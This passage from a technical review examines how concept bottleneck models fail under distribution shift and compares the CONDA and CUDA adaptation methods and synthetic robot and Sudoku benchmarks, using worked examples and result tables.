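1. Substitute the true concepts for the scores and keep the label predictor.
2. Keep the scores and refit the label predictor on labelled images from both domains.
3. Remove a from the vocabulary and refit the label predictor again.

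| Test | Target accuracy, corruption | Target accuracy, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 0% |
| True concepts substituted | 100% | 0% |
| Label predictor refitted on both domains | 100% | 100% |
| a removed, label predictor refitted on both domains | 100% | No predictor is right in both domains |

Substituting the true concepts repairs the corruption but not the background swap, because the scores for the swapped backgrounds were already correct. Refitting the label predictor can repair the swap by setting the weight of b to zero. If a is missing from the vocabulary, refitting can't repair the swap, and any predictor's accuracies in the two domains add up to 100%, as in the earlier example with only a background score. In practice, if a label predictor refitted on the true concepts from both domains still fails, either the vocabulary is incomplete or the label predictor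 is too simple to use the concepts it has.

The order of the tests matters because refitting the label predictor also corrects the errors caused by corruption. The rule "waterbird if a + 2b is above −1.5" classifies every clean and corrupted image correctly, and a refit on the target domain alone could find it. A researcher who began with the refit would therefore blame the label predictor in both cases. Substituting the true concepts first shows that the original weights were adequate for the corrupted images.

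The refit should also use images from both domains. With swapped backgrounds, a refit on target images alone could produce the rule "waterbird if a − 2b is above 0". This rule is always right in the target domain but always wrong in the source domain, because it still depends on the background, but in the opposite direction.

When two failures occur together, repairing one can lower accuracy. If the corruption also affects the images with swapped backgrounds, a waterbird scores −0.2 and −0.8 and a landbird scores −0.8 and −0.2. The model classifies both birds as landbirds, so its accuracy is 50%. Substituting the true concepts lowers the accuracy to 0%, even though the encoder has failed. A researcher should therefore also compare the scores directly with the annotations, and then refit the label predictor on the true concepts.

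If the encoder has failed, the problem may be in the backbone or the concept layer. One way to tell which is to train a new linear classifier for the concept on the backbone's features, using annotated target images. If the classifier works well, the features still contain the concept, and new concept vectors may be enough to fix the problem. If it fails, the backbone has probably lost the information.

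### CONDA's three repairs

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2023), Lee, Chen and colleagues found that retraining only some layers of a network can work better than retraining all of them, and that the best layers to retrain depend on the shift. Choi and colleagues treat a CBM as a two-layer case of this idea. They match the concept layer to Lee and colleagues' input-level shifts and the label predictor to their output-level shifts.

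CONDA (concept-based dynamic adaptation) has one step for each of the three failure modes. It leaves the backbone unchanged and needs no source images, but it does need the mean and covariance of the concept scores in each source class. For each batch of target images, CONDA creates pseudo-labels from the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe, runs the three steps, and then predicts the labels of the same images. It starts the next batch from the adapted model.

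**Aligning the concept scores.** The first step changes the concept vectors C. It measures how far an image's scores v are from each class y in the source domain:

D_y(v) = (v − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (v − μ_y)

Here μ_y is the average score vector of the class and Σ_y its covariance, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where the class varies a lot. With ŷ for the pseudo-label, the step minimises the average over the batch of

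log(D_ŷ(v) / average of D_y(v) over the other classes)

plus λ‖C − C_s‖², a penalty for moving away from the original concept vectors C_s. Take only the score a in the worked example and assume that both classes vary equally. A corrupted waterbird's score of −0.2 is 1.2 from the waterbird average and 0.8 from the landbird average, so the logarithm is log(1.44 / 0.64) ≈ 0.8. Raising the score to 0.5 would lower it to about −2.2.

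With swapped backgrounds, the same step would turn the concept vector for "water background" until waterbirds on land scored high for water.

**Refitting the label predictor.** The second step keeps the new concept vectors and changes W and b. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ × average of (0.99|w| + 0.01w²) over all weights w

Cross-entropy is high when the model gives the pseudo-label a low probability. The penalty shrinks the weights and sets many of them to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

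**Adding residual concepts.** The third step adds r new concept vectors with their own weights and constants, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The objective is

cross-entropy + λ₁ × similarity − λ₂ × coherence

Similarity is the average cosine between new and existing vectors plus the average cosine between pairs of new ones. Coherence, a term adapted from Yeh and colleagues, is the average score of the images nearest to each new vector. The similarity term is lowest when two vectors point in opposite directions, but in a linear model a vector and its opposite carry the same information, so the term can favor a redundant concept.

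### Which step helped

The next table gives accuracy after all three steps, with the change in percentage points in brackets. The last column shows the more accurate of the two classifiers that supply the pseudo-labels.

| Target data | Post-hoc CBM | CBM with learned concepts | Label-free CBM | Better pseudo-label source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 84.4% (+1.8) | 85.1% (−4.6) | 84.6% (+3.3) | 84.1% |
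| CIFAR100-C | 53.9% (+2.4) | 70.8% (−1.5) | 54.8% (+2.6) | 55.3% |
| Waterbirds | 60.7% (+28.7) | 61.1% (+16.1) | 62.7% (+16.5) | 61.1% |
| MetaShift | 93.7% (+9.2) | 93.8% (+3.3) | 93.9% (+10.2) | 94.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 91.2% (+1.5) | 92.5% (−2.5) | 93.2% (+1.4) | 93.7% |

In 14 of the 15 cases, the adapted CBM ended within three points of the better pseudo-label source. CONDA seems to work largely by making the CBM imitate that source, which helps a CBM that was less accurate than the source and harms one that was more accurate. Choi and colleagues give the same reason why the CBM with learned concepts lost accuracy, since it was already more accurate than both sources on the CIFAR sets and Camelyon17.

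Choi and colleagues also ran the steps one at a time to separate their effects. On corrupted images and Camelyon17, aligning the scores alone worked better than the whole method. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, alignment alone made little difference, and refitting the label predictor alone did at least as well as the whole method.

It is unclear which model this experiment used. The text of the ICLR version names the CBM with learned concepts, but the chart's caption names the post-hoc CBM. The caption is more likely to be right, because the text describes improvements on the corrupted images, where the full method made the CBM with learned concepts worse.

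A second experiment varied λ, the penalty for moving the concept vectors. With impulse noise on CIFAR-10, a value of 0.1 worked best. A value of 10 kept the vectors too close to their original positions to repair the encoder, and 0.001 made the adaptation unstable. On Waterbirds, worst-class accuracy fell almost to zero when λ was below 1. The best value there was 10, which almost switched the alignment off and roughly preserved the accuracy from before adaptation. When all three steps ran together, the choice of λ hardly mattered.

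These two experiments are the best evidence that different shifts need different repairs. They still don't identify which part of the predictor has failed, because the worked example shows that a refit can compensate for a faulty encoder.

The residual concepts contributed little to accuracy. Adding them to the other two steps raised the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 94.0% to 94.6% on MetaShift and from 81.9% to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 images with three kinds of noise. They mostly changed low-confidence predictions. On Waterbirds, the benefit levelled off at five new concepts. In a related test with concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder, the new concepts matched their automatically assigned names best when there were four.

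The adapted weights also show what the refit learned. On Waterbirds, land-related concepts began to count in favour of "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this as a successful adjustment to the new correlation and compare it to a human intervention. The rule "waterbird if a − 2b is above 0" in the worked example does the same thing, and such a model would fail again if waterbirds were once more shown on water. On MetaShift the change was less risky. Bed-related concepts lost influence, and shelf-related concepts began to contribute to both "cat" and "dog".

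### How much depends on the pseudo-labels

Choi and colleagues tested how much the pseudo-labels limit CONDA by replacing them with better ones. A refined method compares each image with similar images after mild cropping, flipping and colour changes, and labels it by a vote among them. The last column uses the true labels. All results are for the post-hoc CBM.

| Target data | Usual pseudo-labels | Refined pseudo-labels | True labels |
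|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 84.38% | 90.06% | 96.37% |
| CIFAR100-C | 53.88% | 61.25% | 97.31% |
| Waterbirds | 60.69% | 62.77% | 95.39% |
| MetaShift | 93.69% | 94.07% | 100.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 91.20% | 93.19% | 94.82% |

Refinement helped most with image corruptions. Choi and colleagues explain that cropping and colour changes are low-level shifts, so the vote makes the labels more stable under similar changes. On Waterbirds, refinement added only two points, leaving a gap of almost 33 points to the true labels.

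The gap overstates what better pseudo-labels could achieve on new images. CONDA adapts to each batch before predicting it, so with true labels the model trains on the same labels it is then tested on. It reached 97.3% on CIFAR100-C this way, although the same CBM reached only 66.0% on clean images. The Waterbirds result shows that the model can fit the target images when the labels are right, but the model may still be using the background, because a land background identifies a waterbird perfectly in that domain.

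With strong noise, the pseudo-labels made CONDA harmful. On the MetaShift images with severity-five noise, the zero-shot classifier's accuracy was only 70.5%.

| Model | No adaptation | Alignment only | Refit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 89.0% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 67.6% |
| CBM with learned concepts | 84.0% | 83.4% | 74.9% | 69.0% |

Noise is a low-level shift, so alignment should have been the right repair, but it lowered the post-hoc CBM's accuracy by 27 points and its worst-class accuracy from 85.0% to 27.9%. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the part it changed was working, because the repair may have targeted the wrong labels.

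CONDA also cannot repair the backbone. On Camelyon17 with MedCLIP, it raised the accuracy of the post-hoc and label-free CBMs by less than one point and lowered the accuracy of the CBM with learned concepts by almost three.

### CUDA's error bound

Xu and colleagues start earlier, while the model is still in training. Their method, CUDA (concept-based unsupervised domain adaptation), uses source images with class labels and concept annotations together with unlabelled target images. Like a CEM, it represents each concept by an embedding. They derive CUDA from an upper bound on the error of a label predictor h in the target domain:

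ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S^c(h) + ½d + η^c + R × E_S[‖ĉ − c‖]

The four terms on the right are:

- ε_S^c(h), the error of h in the source domain when its embeddings use the true concepts.
- ½d, half the divergence between these ideal source embeddings and the actual target embeddings. To compute d, one looks for two label predictors whose rate of disagreement differs as much as possible between the domains, and doubles the difference.
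- η^c, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single label predictor can achieve.
- R × E_S[‖ĉ − c‖], the average distance between predicted and true concepts in the source domain, multiplied by a constant. The constant depends on how sharply a label predictor's output can change when its input does.

Applying the bound to the worked example shows how its terms relate to the possible failures. Here the two scores are the embeddings, and the label predictor can be any linear predictor.

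| Quantity | Corruption | Swapped backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds, a removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error with true concepts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½d | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| η^c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concept error in the source domain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bound | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual target error | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With swapped backgrounds, for example, one predictor can use only a and another only b. They always agree in the source domain and always disagree in the target domain, so ½d is 1. The corruption also makes ½d equal to 1. The bound therefore distinguishes an incomplete vocabulary, which raises η^c, from the other two failures. It does not distinguish an encoder failure from a label-predictor failure, because its only term for concept errors concerns the source domain, where the encoder still works. Computing η^c also requires target labels.

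### Why CUDA does not force the distributions to match

CUDA reduces the divergence with a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to predict from an embedding whether the image came from the source or the target domain. The encoder is trained to make this prediction difficult. If it succeeded completely, the concept predictions would have the same distribution in both domains, even if a concept were more common in one than in the other. In an example from Xu and colleagues, birds whose primary colour is brown make up 19% of the source domain and 17% of the target domain.

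They therefore cap the discriminator's loss at a threshold τ when training the encoder:

relaxed loss = min(discriminator loss, τ)

Once the loss reaches τ, making the domains more alike no longer improves the encoder's objective. For an ideal discriminator, the loss is log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions that do not overlap. Xu and colleagues state that the best encoder leaves a divergence of exactly log 2 − τ. But by the formula, any smaller divergence is just as good, so the cap allows the domains to differ without ensuring that they do.

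The results on five of the nine tasks are weak evidence for relaxed alignment, because Xu and colleagues set the cap τ to 0.7 for those tasks. With natural logarithms, which are usual for this loss, an ideal discriminator's loss is at most log 2, or about 0.693, so the cap would have no effect. A real discriminator can do worse than chance, which can push its loss above the cap.

### CUDA's results

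The results below are for the target domain. GH++ is a domain adaptation method that does not use concepts. MNIST, USPS and SVHN contain images of digits, and MNIST-M places MNIST digits on colourful backgrounds. The eleven concepts for digits describe shapes, such as "ring" and "arc".

| Source and target | Concepts, CBM | Concepts, CUDA | Classes, CBM | Classes, CUDA | Classes, GH++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
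| Waterbirds, 2 classes | 93.6% | 94.6% | 74.8% | 92.9% | 45.7% |
| Waterbirds, 200 species | 93.5% | 95.2% | 63.9% | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| CUB to swapped Waterbirds | 93.4% | 94.6% | 63.9% | 74.7% | 79.5% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 86.3% | 98.5% | 49.7% | 95.2% | 59.4% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 89.6% | 95.2% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST to USPS | 90.7% | 98.8% | 61.8% | 96.0% | 93.4% |

CUDA was more accurate than the plain CBM on every task. It gained 2 to 6 points on the three tasks with photographs of skin conditions, where the target images show different skin tones. GH++ did better than CUDA on both tasks with 200 bird species. Xu and colleagues suggest that GH++ balances classification against alignment in a way that helps when there are many classes.

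The move from MNIST to MNIST-M is a low-level shift when the concepts are shapes, because the new background does not change the digit. CUDA improved concept predictions by 12 points on this shift and class predictions by 46, which is consistent with repairing a faulty encoder. On the two-class Waterbirds task, it improved concept predictions by only 1 point and class predictions by 18. Much of that gain in class predictions may have come from information in the embeddings that the concept scores do not express. CUDA trains the encoder and the label predictor together, so its results alone cannot show which of the two had failed.

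Xu and colleagues also tested CONDA. On the two-class task, it raised the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 53.1% to 70.2%. With 200 species, it lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 0.8%, probably because the zero-shot classifier that supplied its pseudo-labels was only 1.9% accurate. Poor pseudo-labels cannot fully explain the results on skin photographs, where CONDA lowered accuracy on one task from 72.1% to 13.1% even though the zero-shot classifier reached 69.8%. The comparison also favours CUDA, which trains on annotated source images that CONDA does not have.

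### Changing one factor at a time

The synthetic benchmarks of Skirzyński and colleagues let a researcher change one part of the problem and keep the rest fixed, which real datasets rarely allow. In one benchmark, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. A program draws each robot from nine body parts and assigns its type by a known rule, so the researcher knows the true concepts and how important each one is.

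In one experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues isolated the effect of a missing concept. The robots in their images had pointy or flat feet, with five subtypes of each shape. The training images contained six of the ten subtypes, and the test images contained all ten. One CBM had a single concept for foot shape, and another had a separate concept for each of the six subtypes in the training images, as if annotators had listed only what they had seen. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept value with the true one.

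| Robots in the test | One concept for foot shape | Six foot subtypes as concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar foot subtype | 93% | 92% |
| New foot subtype | 91% | 77% |

Correcting the foot concepts did not help the CBM with six subtypes when a robot had a new type of foot, because all six foot concepts were correctly absent and no other concept indicated whether the feet were pointy. This matches the worked example with a removed, except that other concepts still helped. The new subtypes appeared in 40% of the test images and made this CBM less accurate than an ordinary network, even after every concept was corrected.

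A CEM can pass on information beyond its concepts, but it did not outperform the ordinary network either. Its embeddings did contain the missing shape, but in a form that a label predictor trained on the source domain could not use. A classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with new feet recognised the shape in 99% of cases, while classifiers trained on familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones.

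Another experiment shows that substituting true concepts needs a control. When CLIP had labelled the training concepts, correcting every concept lowered a label-free CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues then substituted the model's own concept predictions, rounded to yes or no, and accuracy fell by a similar amount even though this corrected nothing. The loss came mainly from discarding the exact scores, which had carried leaked information about the label. A fair test therefore compares accuracy using the true concepts with accuracy using the model's rounded predictions, not its original scores. Models with a bypass, such as MixCEM, need a further check, because damaged information can still reach the label predictor after the substitution.

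The result of the substitution test also depends on the source of the true concepts. A simulated expert and a language model each labelled about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain in accuracy and the language model's achieved 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping only their answers about knees also swapped their results. Average annotation accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the substitution test is reliable.

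A change to the label predictor can also hide an encoder failure, as happened with knees, which the encoder recognised no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight of that concept to zero, the CBM became more accurate before any corrections because it no longer used a bad score. Correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original CBM, which was the more accurate of the two after correction. Refitting the label predictor after deployment could have the same effect, since it may reduce the weight of a concept that the encoder can no longer recognise. This would raise accuracy without fixing the encoder, and would make later corrections less useful.

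Small errors in the concepts can also greatly reduce label accuracy when the label depends on many concepts. In the second benchmark, a model checks a Sudoku board with 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 conditions hold. At a lower image resolution, each concept prediction was a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. If errors are independent, an error rate of 1% per concept affects 24% of boards, and a rate of 3% affects 56%. Label accuracy can therefore drop sharply even when the encoder's accuracy on each concept has barely changed.

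### Diagnosis without labels or annotations

Unlabelled target images can be enough to detect that something has changed. In the worked example, the corruption is obvious because scores of −0.2 and −0.8 never occur in the source domain. The swapped backgrounds are harder to notice because each score is still positive for half of the images. One has to compare the scores jointly to see that a and b, which used to have the same sign, now always have opposite signs. If a is missing, one cannot detect the swap from unlabelled scores, because b has the same distribution in both domains.

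Even a visible change in the scores does not show which part failed. Suppose the backgrounds still match the birds but a fault in the encoder reverses the sign of b. A waterbird on water then scores 1 and −1, the same as a waterbird on land under the swap. The scores, predictions and class labels are the same in both cases, but only the first is an encoder failure, so someone has to look at the backgrounds to tell them apart.

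| Available for the target domain | What a researcher can find out |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled images | Whether the distribution of scores or predictions has changed |
| Images before and after a known low-level shift | Which scores the encoder wrongly changes |
| Class labels | The accuracy, and whether a refit on both domains can restore it |
| Concept annotations | Which scores are wrong |
| Class labels and concept annotations | Whether the encoder, the label predictor or the vocabulary is at fault |

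A researcher needs some true labels to confirm that pseudo-labels are accurate under the shift, and general methods for diagnosing shifts do not remove this need. *CausalShift* (2026) describes a framework that attributes a loss of accuracy to a change in p(x) or in p(y|x) and then selects an adaptation method. Both shifts in the worked example are changes in p(x), but they need different repairs.

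A small sample of annotations is often enough to detect a serious encoder failure. With 100 annotated images, an accuracy estimate of about 90% for one concept has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The sample should cover each heavily weighted concept separately, since one unreliable concept, such as the robots' knees, can account for most of the errors.
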